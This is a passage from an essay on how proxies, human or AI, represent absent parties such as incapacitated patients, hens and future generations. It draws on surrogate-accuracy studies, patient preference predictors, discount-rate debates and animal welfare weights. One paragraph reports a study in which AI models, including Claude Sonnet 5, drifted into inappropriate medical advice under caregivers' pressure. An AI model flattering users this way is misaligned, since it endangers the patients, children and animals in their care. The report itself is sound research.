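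The argument builds on the work of the philosopher Alan Gewirth. An *agent* is a being that acts for purposes it has chosen. Whatever those purposes are, it needs certain things to pursue them, such as life, health, food, shelter and enough mental balance to act on what it wants. Every agent therefore has a reason to protect its own access to these things. Anyone who believes that all humans have equal rights must then protect other people's access too, including that of people not yet born.

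This also suggests a way around the non-identity problem. If people have these rights simply because they are agents, a government can compare two policies, one of which would leave whoever is alive in 2150 without food, even though the policies would produce different people.

Beyleveld and colleagues would have a constitutional court strike down laws that violate future people's basic rights, and leave guesses about their tastes to something like an advisory council. This seems sensible, because the court would have more power than the council, and we have better evidence about future people's basic needs than about their tastes.

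Extending these rights to hens would require a separate argument, since Beyleveld and colleagues grant them only to agents. But the factual part of the argument applies to hens too, as there is little doubt that starvation and untreated injuries are bad for them. The egg producer's proxy and the abolitionist's proxy agreed about ammonia and mites for much the same reason. When basic interests are at stake and nothing of similar importance conflicts with them, designers with very different values are likely to give their proxies similar instructions.

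The reply works less well when basic interests conflict. For example, a fox needs to eat, and the hen it hunts needs to survive. A proxy for animals in general can list both needs and still have no basis for a recommendation. A proxy for hens alone avoids this problem only because the designer left the fox out. Anima International includes how far to intervene in nature among the questions that divide animal ethicists.

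Generations can conflict in the same way. Parfit's depletion case is fairly easy if the early gains are luxuries and the later losses include food or health, because the more basic interest takes priority. But suppose a region has groundwater that doesn't refill, and people will need all of it to survive a drought in 2100, while other people will need all of it to survive another in 2150. Beyleveld and colleagues accept that ranking needs by importance does not always settle such conflicts. They would then use a procedure whose result binds everyone, including those who disagree. The people of 2150 can't take part, so they would need a proxy there too, and somebody would have to design that proxy.

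Changes in technology also make it hard to know what future people will need. People in fifty years will need safe water, but whether they need the groundwater under the egg farm depends on what it costs them to purify water or bring it from elsewhere. A designer who expects cheap purification might let the farm pollute, and one who doesn't might forbid it. Their proxies would give opposite advice despite agreeing that people will need safe water. Evidence can narrow this disagreement because it is about a forecast, but a fifty-year forecast is uncertain enough that a designer's optimism can still affect the proxy's advice.

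Technology could also change an absent party's interests. Anima International mentions that animals might be engineered to enjoy life inside a factory farm. A hen engineered this way wouldn't suffer from crowding, so a proxy concerned only with suffering would have nothing to report. Studying her needs wouldn't settle whether anyone should create her. Baum raises a similar possibility for people. If an AI gives standing only to ordinary humans, and they would rather not have technologically enhanced successors, those successors may never exist.

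### What the two standards leave open

A designer can tell a proxy to use substituted judgment or best interests, but either standard still requires the proxy to make its own judgments.

| Group | Left open by substituted judgment | Left open by best interests |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | Which of their answers express real opinions | Whether to overrule what they say |
| People who have lost capacity | Whether earlier or present wishes count, and what the person would have said about things she never considered | How to trade comfort against a longer life |
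| Animals | How much the animal would understand about its options | How to trade safety against freedom, and whether a painless death is a harm |
| Future people | Which possible people to imagine, and what culture they would have | Which needs come first, which generation gives way, and what technology will be available |

Substituted judgment works best for someone who has left a detailed record. It allows for unusual people, such as a patient who would refuse a treatment that almost everyone else would accept. It is much harder to apply to a hen during a bird flu outbreak, because she doesn't know about the virus. A proxy could ask what she would choose if she did know, but a hen who understood viruses would be so unlike any real hen that the proxy would largely be making her up.

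The standard can fail altogether for future people. Suppose a proxy asks those who would live after Parfit's depletion whether they approve of it. They might well say yes, because otherwise they would never have been born. Those who would live after conservation could approve of conservation for the same reason, which would leave the proxy no way to choose between the two policies.

The best-interests standard avoids this, because a proxy can compare how well people would live under each policy without asking them to vote on their own existence. It also lets a proxy keep alcohol away from an animal that likes it. But it requires a view of what makes a life go well, which someone has to supply. Two proxies could sincerely follow the best interests of the woman with dementia and still disagree. One might think that her present enjoyment is what matters, and the other that a good life for her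 has to fit the values she lived by.

### How much room each group leaves

Non-users leave the least room for the designer's values, because they can contradict a proxy in their own words. People who have lost capacity come next if they left a good record, but they leave more room if that record is sparse or conflicts with how they behave now.

A proxy for living animals leaves more room for the designer's own values. Experiments can show that the proxy is wrong about an animal's interest in nests or pasture, but not about whether a hen's life is worth living. Of the four groups, future people leave the most room for the designer's values, because nothing they do can prove a proxy wrong while it still matters.

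Arguably, the last two should be swapped. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, assumed that people in five hundred years would be "very much like us". If so, designers know from their own experience what thirst will be like for those people, whereas nobody knows what it is like to be a hen. The swap seems right for basic needs. But the egg farm's hens can at least show which room they prefer, while people in five hundred years can't show anyone how they would divide scarce water between their own generation and the next.

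Animals that do not exist yet probably leave more room for the designer's own values than any of these groups. They have no behaviour to study, and designers can't assume that the animals' needs will match their own. Breeders also partly decide what the animals will want, so an egg company could choose both the proxy for its future hens and the kind of hen it represents.

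## Evidence that human proxies substitute their own preferences

Nobody can check a hen trustee's votes against what the hens would have said, but researchers can do something close to that with medical proxies. When a patient cannot decide about treatment, doctors often ask a relative, called a *surrogate* in the medical literature, to judge what the patient would have chosen. This is known as substituted judgment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that there is no way to find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so most researchers use imagined illnesses. A patient who can still decide reads about a coma, say, and states which treatments he would want. His surrogate separately predicts his answers. If she also says what she would want for herself, researchers can see whether her predictions are closer to his wishes or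 to her own.

### How often surrogates are right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which surrogates predicted patients' answers about treatment. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive, such as a ventilator or CPR. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects results for scenarios involving cognitive impairment and reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

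Even a high accuracy score may not show that the surrogate knows the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered whether the patient would want tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have scored 97.5%. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

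Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

In the stroke example, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes. At those rates, their answers would match about 95.1% of the time by chance, and they actually matched 96% of the time. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. It was lower in the other three scenarios, and as low as −0.02 in one.

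It is unclear whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. One small study in the dementia review linked earlier discussions to considerably higher accuracy, but *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites others in which they made no difference. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their minds unpredictably, so even a surrogate who remembered every conversation would make mistakes.

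### Whose wishes the predictions resemble

*Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) examined why surrogates wrongly predict which treatments another person would want. In one study, 60 students predicted a parent's wishes. In another, surrogates chosen by 361 elderly outpatients predicted those patients' wishes. All the surrogates also said what they would want for themselves in the same situations. In both studies, their predictions resembled their own wishes more than the other person's, and most of their errors came from wrongly assuming that the other person agreed with them.

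This is *projection*, assuming that another person wants what you want. Couples do this too. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people with romantic partners to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and predict their partner's. Participants expected their partner to decide much as they would. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) reports that spouses projected regardless of whether they had discussed the matter or the patient had formally appointed them.

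Hartwich suspected self-appointed spokesmen for the future of promoting their own agendas. Most of these surrogates presumably had no agenda and were trying to get the answer right. People can therefore substitute their own preferences without acting in bad faith, and a designer can't prevent this just by choosing someone honest.

Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, examined only surrogates' wrong predictions of what seriously ill hospital patients wanted. In 144 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogate wrongly predicted whether the patient wanted CPR, and 62.5% of those predictions matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. In 294 pairs, the surrogate wrongly predicted whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, and 88.4% of those predictions matched what the surrogate wanted.

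The figure for CPR is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only two possible answers and some wrong predictions would match the surrogate's wishes by chance. The comparison also doesn't show whether the surrogate's wish shaped the prediction or the reverse. A woman who mistakenly believes that her husband wants CPR may want it for him out of respect for that belief about his wishes, so her wish and her prediction would match without any projection. Fagerlin and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking surrogates what they would want for themselves.

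An experiment by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, shows when a proxy's own wishes matter most. They gave 1,445 American adults short stories about an unconscious 85-year-old in hospital, and asked whether the patient's spouse should choose life-extending treatment or comfort care. The researchers varied at random whether the patient had asked in writing for one or the other, or had left no clear wishes. They also asked what treatment the respondents would want. For patients with dementia, these percentages of respondents chose life extension:

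| Respondent's own wish | Patient's wishes unclear | Patient asked for comfort care | Patient asked for life extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort care only | 11% | 5% | 66% |
| Invasive treatment only if it restores health | 17% | 7% | 69% |
| Invasive treatment in either case | 51% | 16% | 84% |

When the patient's wishes were unclear, respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves differed by 40 percentage points from those who wanted invasive treatment in either case. The difference shrank to 11 points if the patient had asked for comfort care and 18 if the patient had asked for life extension. So respondents relied much more on their own preferences when they didn't know the patient's, as one would expect if designers rely on their own values where evidence is missing.

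The respondents were strangers to an imaginary patient, so they may have relied on their own views more than a spouse would. But knowledge of the illness did not always bring them closer to the patient's wishes. When a patient with dementia had asked for life extension, 74% of respondents who didn't mention experience of dementia or end-of-life decisions followed the request, against 47% of those who did. Some of them may have knowingly overruled the patient for what they saw as the patient's own good. They would then be choosing best interests over substituted judgment, which researchers can't always distinguish from projection.

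### When projection is rational

Fagerlin and colleagues also found that surrogates predicted correctly more often when they projected their own views than when they guessed against them. This makes sense if surrogates and patients usually have similar preferences.

Suppose Ruth has to predict 100 yes-or-no decisions for her husband Sam, and they would agree on 80. If she always predicts that Sam wants what she wants, she gets 80 right, compared with about 50 if she tosses a coin. More generally, the accuracy of projecting her own preferences equals the share of decisions they agree on, so it beats a coin toss whenever they agree on more than half.

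All 20 of Ruth's mistakes match her own wishes, so they would all count as projection by a measure like Marks and Arkes's. She is still right four times out of five, which is better than the average surrogate in Shalowitz's review. But she would give the same answers if Sam changed his mind about everything, which makes her a dictator by the definition used earlier for a proxy that simply expresses its designer's will.

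She could do better if she had some evidence about him. Say that Ruth would want a certain treatment, but half remembers Sam saying that he wouldn't, and that such memories are right 60% of the time. If q is the reliability of the memory, and it doesn't depend on what Sam wants, the probability that he wants the treatment after all is

s(1 − q) / (s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q).

With s = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the probability that Sam wants the treatment is about 73%. Ruth should predict that he does, even though the only thing she remembers him saying suggests otherwise. Now suppose she has a similar memory of an uncle with whom she would agree on only 30 decisions in 100. The probability falls to 22%, so she should trust the memory. If she predicts that her uncle wants the treatment, as she did for Sam, she will be wrong in nearly four out of five such cases.

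Projection is therefore a sensible starting point for a proxy who resembles the party, provided she gives it up when the evidence is strong enough. But she needs some idea of how alike they are, and that may vary by question. Ruth and Sam might agree about ventilators and disagree about nursing homes. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, note that surrogates may rely on a shared background instead of knowledge of the particular patient.

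Nicholas and colleagues recommend that older people choose surrogates whose treatment preferences are similar to their own. A surrogate who projects his own preferences onto the patient would then be closer to what the patient wants. This seems more realistic than requiring surrogates to stop projecting, given how common projection is. A patient can choose such a surrogate while he is well, but hens and future people would depend on the designer to find one for them.

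### Predicting patients without a surrogate

If surrogates often succeed because they resemble the patient, a computer might do as well with data on similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces this idea to 2007 and describes the detailed proposal that Annette Rid and David Wendler published in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about imagined illnesses and collecting details such as their age, religion and education. A *patient preference predictor* would use patterns in the data to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

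In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 participants in the Swiss part of a survey on ageing to test three models that predict whether a person would want CPR. One model was trained on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in health records, and the third on richer information about personal preferences. Each model predicted the person's choice more accurately than their partner did, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

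The partners were about 58% accurate, according to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast about the study. Its hosts add that many partners said they didn't know. If the researchers counted those answers as errors, part of the model's lead comes from always giving an answer. The best model is only slightly more accurate than the surrogates in Shalowitz's review, who averaged 68%, though the questions were different.

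The hosts also report that demographic facts such as age and sex predicted people's answers better than their values did. A model that relies on such facts can replace the patient's preference with the usual preference of people like him, even though it isn't projecting a wish of its own. It will tend to mispredict the preferences of patients who are unusual for their group.

A *personalised patient preference predictor* (P4) is meant to avoid this by fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own writing and records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal against its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, though they have not yet finished a prototype. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient has left relevant evidence, people can read it directly, with more context than a model would keep, and that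 if there is no such evidence, the model will produce something plausible that may mislead them.

The dilemma seems too neat, because most patients fall somewhere in between. A thousand old emails might contain many weak hints, and a model might weigh them better than a tired daughter could. But the second half of the dilemma is a real worry, because a daughter with nothing to go on may at least notice that she is guessing, whereas a fluent answer from a model could hide that from her.

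Other researchers have given general-purpose language models examples of a person's choices instead of retraining them. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 some of the treatment choices of 50 simulated cancer patients and had it predict others. It was right about 70% of the time with 28 examples per patient. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The same group reported better results for 605 simulated kidney patients in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, where GPT-4 reached 75.5% accuracy after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after five. The researchers generated both sets of simulated patients from real patients' answers. Simulated patients may well be more consistent than real ones, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures could be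 too high or too low for current use.

The highest agreement came from people who could instruct the proxy themselves. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) had 15 people in Singapore train an AI agent to represent them in advance care planning, in which people record their wishes in case they later lose capacity. The participants considered five situations in which they might need CPR, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. The sample was small and the agent had fresh instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agent would perform ten years later. But it does suggest that absent parties are represented less accurately because they can't instruct their proxies.

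Surrogates may not want to give up control to tools that predict patients' preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors if they improved accuracy. The other five said they would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many surrogates also thought that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. A more accurate predictor will not reduce substitution if the surrogate feels free to ignore it.

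An AI adviser can also reinforce a surrogate's own preference. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, wrote 450 cases in which someone sought advice for an elderly parent, a child or an animal. They kept the medical facts the same and varied what the caregiver asked for. In cases that a model had first answered well, a request for worse care made inappropriate advice within five exchanges 10 to 51 percentage points more likely than in an ordinary conversation, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, went along with unnecessary acid-reducing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still objecting to it.

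For 112 of the cases about older adults, the study also compared requests from the patient with the same requests from the patient's adult child. Overall, who asked made little difference, and the models often failed to ask the child what the parent wanted. A daughter who projects her own wishes onto her father could therefore consult an AI, hear her view repeated in medical language, and become more confident that it is his.

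### Speaking for an imagined future generation

The best-known experiments on representing future people come from Future Design, a research programme associated with the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo. *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance* (Tasaki and Kameyama, 2024) summarises his view that today's governance systems don't properly account for the future consequences of decisions, so democracy, markets and science need new mechanisms to reinforce them. One such mechanism is to have some living people speak as members of a later generation.

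Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo (2017) tried this in the laboratory in *Negotiating with the Future*. Groups of three played in sequence, each standing for a generation, and divided whatever they earned among themselves. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group; otherwise they stayed the same. Four groups would earn 9,000 yen in total if they all took the larger sum (3,600, 2,700, 1,800 and 900 yen), and 10,800 if they all took the smaller one. But each group earns more for itself by taking the larger sum.

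In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of the later generations. With such a member present, 60% chose the sustainable option, which meant giving up money for people who came after them, compared with 28% without one.

The game doesn't test whether the negotiator understood the later groups, because everyone knew they would want more money. In a real town, someone who speaks for the people of 2060 has to work out whether they would prefer a new reservoir, lower public debt or a preserved forest, and may just pick the one he likes best.

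The researchers' request may also have hinted at the choice they wanted. A stricter test would change the game so that the larger sum sometimes helped later groups, and would tell only the negotiator when it did. If he still argued for the smaller sum in those cases, he would be following the hint rather than the later groups' interests.

Tasaki and Kameyama describe an article by Maija Setälä that distinguishes misrepresentation of future generations from negligence towards them. The Future Design result is good evidence that a proxy can reduce negligence, at least in a laboratory, but it provides almost no evidence about misrepresentation.

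### Parties whose answers never come

Even in medicine, researchers check surrogates only against people who can still answer for themselves. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who has lost capacity may die without regaining it, and that illness may have changed one who recovers, so his answer now may differ from the one he would have given before. They recommend comparing methods on people who can still answer and using whichever does best. This assumes that the method also works for people who can't.

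That is a modest assumption when both groups are elderly patients facing the same treatments. It is less safe for hens, but part of it can be tested. Before running a preference test, researchers could ask several would-be proxies to predict the result, then record who was right. The scientists who tested cows' demand for pasture in effect predicted their own result, and they were wrong. A proxy who predicted well on nests and lighting would deserve some trust on similar questions, but her record would give little reason to trust her on whether a painless death harms a hen.

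A designer who wants to represent future people could score old predictions about what people today would want. If people in 1976 wrote down what the people of 2026 would want, people alive now can say whether they were right. This would show whether predicting preferences fifty years ahead tends to work, and on which subjects, although the next fifty years may bring different kinds of change.

Without such tests, a proxy doesn't know how similar she is to the party, so she can't tell when to stop projecting. Similarity will be high for some basic needs. A person who would hate to breathe ammonia will guess correctly that hens are better off without it, but she may be wrong about perches if she judges them by how much she would hate to spend the night on a wooden pole. Surrogates were right 68% of the time about other people, most of whom they had known for years and could have asked. Proxies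 for hens or for the people of 2150 would probably do worse on anything beyond basic needs.

A designer can at least make projection easier to spot by having proxies write down what they would want for themselves before they give advice. If a proxy's advice always matches her own wishes, she may resemble the absent party, as Ruth resembles Sam, but the designer has good reason to ask what evidence would have changed her advice.

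## Numerical weights for animals and future people

A relative speaking for a patient may not notice that she is describing her own wishes. A designer's choice is easier to see in a numerical weight, because somebody has to write down the number.

Suppose a policy gives 100 people 1 unit of welfare each and costs 1,000 hens 0.5 units each. A unit is a fixed share of an individual's own range, from the worst that a member of its species can feel to the best. The people gain 100 units and the hens lose 500. If a hen's unit counts for w of a person's, the policy does more good than harm when

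100 > 500w, which means w < 0.2.

The policy passes by 5 units if the weight w is 0.19 and fails by 5 if it is 0.21. Even if people agreed on everything that will happen to the hens and the humans, whoever sets w would still decide whether the policy passes.

The number need not be arbitrary, though. It depends on how strongly hens can feel, which is a factual question, and on whether equally strong feelings matter equally in hens and people, which is an ethical one. The discount rate for future people also mixes facts and ethics, and economists have argued about it for much longer.

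### What goes into a discount rate

Economists often calculate the yearly rate with a formula named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

The first term, δ (delta), is the rate of pure time preference. It sets how much less a given amount of welfare counts for each year of delay, regardless of how rich the recipients are. At a δ of 0.1%, suffering in 100 years counts for about 90% as much as the same suffering today, and at 1.5% it counts for 23%. Choosing δ is an ethical decision, and δ is the term most like the weight on a hen, because it makes people count for less just for living later.

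The growth rate of consumption per person, g, is a forecast. If people keep getting richer, losing one euro will hurt future people less than it would hurt us.

The parameter η (eta) determines how much less an extra euro is worth to someone richer. When η is 1, an extra euro is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and when η is 2 it is worth a quarter as much. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, warn that economists use η for several things. It can express an ethical judgement about how much society should mind inequality between generations, or describe how people actually spread their spending over their lives.

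The product ηg therefore reduces the value of future money without treating future people as less important. It can also raise that value. If δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the discount rate is −1%, and a euro of future harm counts for more than a euro of harm today. But g is an average, and the people who drink the groundwater under the egg farm in fifty years may be poorer than most, in which case the formula would understate their loss.

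### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change for the British government. William Nordhaus, an American economist who had built an influential climate model, thought Stern's rate was far too low. The table shows their usual rates and what each implies about a million dollars of harm in 100 years.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today |
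|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about $4,700 |

On Stern's figures, it would be worth spending about fifty times as much to prevent the harm as on Nordhaus's. Drupp and colleagues put Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%, the rate his δ and η give if growth slows to 1.5%. At that rate, the harm counts as about $12,300, still a twentieth of Stern's figure.

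Most of the gap between the two discount rates comes from δ and η, and little of it from the different growth forecasts. If Stern and Nordhaus had swapped growth rates but kept their own δ and η, Stern would have got 2.1% and Nordhaus 4.1%.

Nordhaus could object that these numbers aren't his ethical opinions, since he chose them to fit the returns that people accept in markets. Stern's δ also contains a forecast, because he set it above zero only to allow for the chance of human extinction. But Nordhaus's approach seems to avoid the objection to proxies by having the designer set the weight from what people do rather than from his own values.

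### Reading the weight off behaviour

The designer would still have to decide which behaviour to observe and how to observe it. Baum cites measured time preferences ranging from −6% to infinity, and a designer who picks the method whose result he thinks best is again relying on his own values.

Markets don't provide a single discount rate either. According to Drupp and colleagues, short-term government bills returned about 0.8% a year after inflation worldwide between 1900 and 2016, and longer-term government bonds about 1.8%. A million dollars of harm in 100 years counts as about $451,000 today at the first rate and $168,000 at the second.

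The behaviour is also limited as evidence, because it shows how people trade their own present against their own future. A woman's choice to take 100 euros now over 105 next year doesn't show how much harm she may do to someone in 2150 for the sake of 100 euros today, and that person can't bid against her in the market.

Some economists see nothing wrong with this. Baum quotes Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 called it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Someone who agrees has a good reason to use market rates. But that is a view about who has standing, and data on bond yields cannot show that it is correct.

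### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues identified 627 economists who had published on discounting and asked them in 2014 what rate governments should use for projects that affect later generations. They received 185 sets of numerical answers.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0% | 0.5% | 8% |
| η | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| g | −2% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Recommended rate | 0% | 2% | 10% |

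The experts disagreed about both the ethics and the forecast. Their most common answer for δ was zero, and 38% gave 0.1% or less. Many didn't use the simple formula to reach their recommendation, and some mentioned considerations it omits. For example, those who commented on uncertainty recommended lower rates on average, which makes sense if a cautious society should save more in case growth is slower than expected.

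They agreed more on the final rate than on its inputs. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. This narrows the dispute but leaves much unsettled, because a million dollars of harm in 100 years counts as about $370,000 at 1% and $52,000 at 3%.

The experts surveyed also said how far the rate should depend on justice towards future generations and how far on expected financial returns. Their answers imply that an expert who relied only on returns would recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice. So the result depends on the designer's approach. That isn't evidence of bias, since nobody has shown that the experts chose an approach to suit themselves. But people alive today gain from a high rate, so the experts could all share a bias towards one.

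### Two changes of policy in the United States

American regulators have changed their official discount rate twice in recent years. Their main guidance is Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, tells agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* notes that OMB directed agencies to use rates of 3% and 7% in the 2003 version. The 3% rate applies to effects on consumption and the 7% rate to effects on investment.

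In November 2023, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced both earlier discount rates with a default of 2%. OMB presented this as fairly straightforward, on the grounds that the real return on long-term government debt is a good measure of the discount rate. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell describes the method as almost identical to the one that produced 3% in 2003, but with newer data. The fall from 3% to 2% was therefore largely a response to evidence, although the decision to base the rate on government debt was not.

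In an executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register), President Trump told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, OMB's director also replaced the 2023 guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). For regulations, agencies now use discount rates of 3% and 7% again.

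Under the old discount rates, the million dollars of harm in 100 years counted as about $52,000 or $1,150, depending on the rate used. It then counted as $138,000 under the revised rate, and now the original figures apply again. These changes came entirely from the choice of discount rate, since nothing about the people of the next century had changed.

Trump's order aimed to cut regulation. It required agencies to identify ten rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and it did not mention discounting. High discount rates suit that aim because they make long-term protections harder to justify. But OMB had rewritten much else in 2023, including its guidance on effects abroad, so the order doesn't prove that anyone chose 7% to get a particular result. Supporters of the lower rate also considered its results. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA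 Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* praises the lower rate partly because it favours policies that protect future generations, and also raises a legal objection to the reversal.

Each side claims expert support. The Initiative reports that experts widely back 2%, whereas *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) argues that most of OMB's own reviewers thought central parts of the new discounting approach were ill-advised. Both may be right, because economists can accept 2% for effects a century away and still object to it as a default for every regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, notes in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* that the rate "reflects a normative policy choice made by the analyst".

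### Estimating a weight for a hen

The most thorough attempt to estimate weights for animals comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that worked on the problem from May 2021 to October 2022. It estimated the *welfare range* of 11 farmed species, the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, relative to the same difference in humans. The researchers assumed *hedonism*, the view that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. They also assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Given both assumptions, a hen's welfare range can serve as w.

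Nobody can measure how intense a hen's pain is, so the researchers started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. From these they listed more than 90 traits that might go with stronger feelings, such as reversal learning, the ability to drop a habit that no longer brings a reward. They then searched the scientific literature for signs of each trait in each species.

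Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned these findings into numbers. They converted a verdict of "likely yes" into a probability between 75% and 100% that the species has the trait, and "unknown" into zero. They used these probabilities to simulate each species 10,000 times, adding up its traits each time. Traits that the researchers felt confident about counted five times as much as the others. They divided each total by the human total, assuming that humans have every trait, and adjusted the result for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

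They did this with eight models and gave each model equal weight. Some of the models transform the totals before dividing them, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose a hen's traits add up to half the human total. A model that uses the untransformed totals gives her a weight of 0.5, while one that cubes them first gives her 0.125. In the example at the start of this section, the policy would fail on the first model and pass on the second.

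These are some of the published estimates, after the adjustment for whether the animal can feel:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

At the median estimate for chickens, the 1,000 hens lose the equivalent of 166 human units, so the policy fails. But Rethink Priorities accepts that several changes to its estimates could be reasonable. Rejecting hedonism might cut them by up to about two-thirds, which would lower the chicken figure to 0.11 and make the policy pass. The estimates may also be too high because scientists seldom publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait. The organisation thinks a reduction of 25% to 50% might be fair for this reason, which would put the chicken figure between 0.25 and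 0.17. The threshold for the policy to pass is in the middle of that range.

Other choices lower the estimates. Counting unknown traits as absent lowers the scores of animals that few people have studied, so an animal's weight depends partly on which species scientists have found interesting. Rethink Priorities suspects that this largely explains the low scores of carp and salmon. The choice of average can also matter. In Duffy's results, the mean and median are almost the same for chickens (0.326 and 0.327) but far apart for shrimp (0.19 and 0.029), so a designer who used the mean would count shrimp more than six times as much as one who used the median.

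The weights clearly depend on their designers, who choose the method, but the designers don't fully control the results. Rethink Priorities' method gives bees larger welfare ranges than salmon. The researchers find this implausible, but they let it stand, partly because they knew of no way to adjust it that wasn't arbitrary.

Rethink Priorities describes the estimates from its Moral Weights Project as placeholders. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) praises the work but thinks that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, trust the numbers too much.

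### Publishing the assumptions and testing a range

One way to limit the designer's power is to publish everything that went into the weight. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* argues that people compare species whenever they divide money between them, and that without explicit weights the comparison goes unexamined. This seems right, since a charity that splits its budget evenly between hens and people has made a comparison even if it never wrote down a number.

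Publication also lets critics test how much a choice affects the results. One step in estimating whether an animal can feel uses an exponent of ¼. Duffy calls this value "somewhat arbitrary", says ½ or ⅙ would be equally justified, and invites others to try them. This works well when critics have the skill and motive to rerun the model, and when someone with power listens to them. Rerunning the model doesn't show which exponent to use, though. Hens and future people also can't check the calculations themselves, so they depend on others to do it.

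A designer can also run the calculation over a range of weights, a form of *sensitivity analysis*. Suppose the policy harmed each hen by 0.05 units instead of 0.5. The threshold would rise from 0.2 to 2, well above the whole published range for chickens, and the designer could approve the policy without settling on a weight. In the original example, the threshold falls inside the range, so the analysis shows only that the decision depends on the weight, which is useful to know before anyone pays for more research on hens.

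Someone also has to decide how wide the range should be. A measure that costs $3,000 and prevents a million dollars of harm in 100 years is worth buying at Stern's discount rate and at Nordhaus's, but not at the 7% rate in current American guidance. For animals, Duffy cautions that the published ranges reflect uncertainty within the chosen method, but not about the method itself. Someone who thinks the traits have little to do with the strength of feelings has no reason to expect the true figure to lie between 0.002 and 0.869.

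### Averaging over moral theories

Rethink Priorities averaged over eight ways of estimating how strongly animals feel, and assumed hedonism in all of them. A designer who is unsure about the ethics could average over moral theories too. She would multiply the weight each theory implies by how likely she thinks the theory is to be true, then add up the results.

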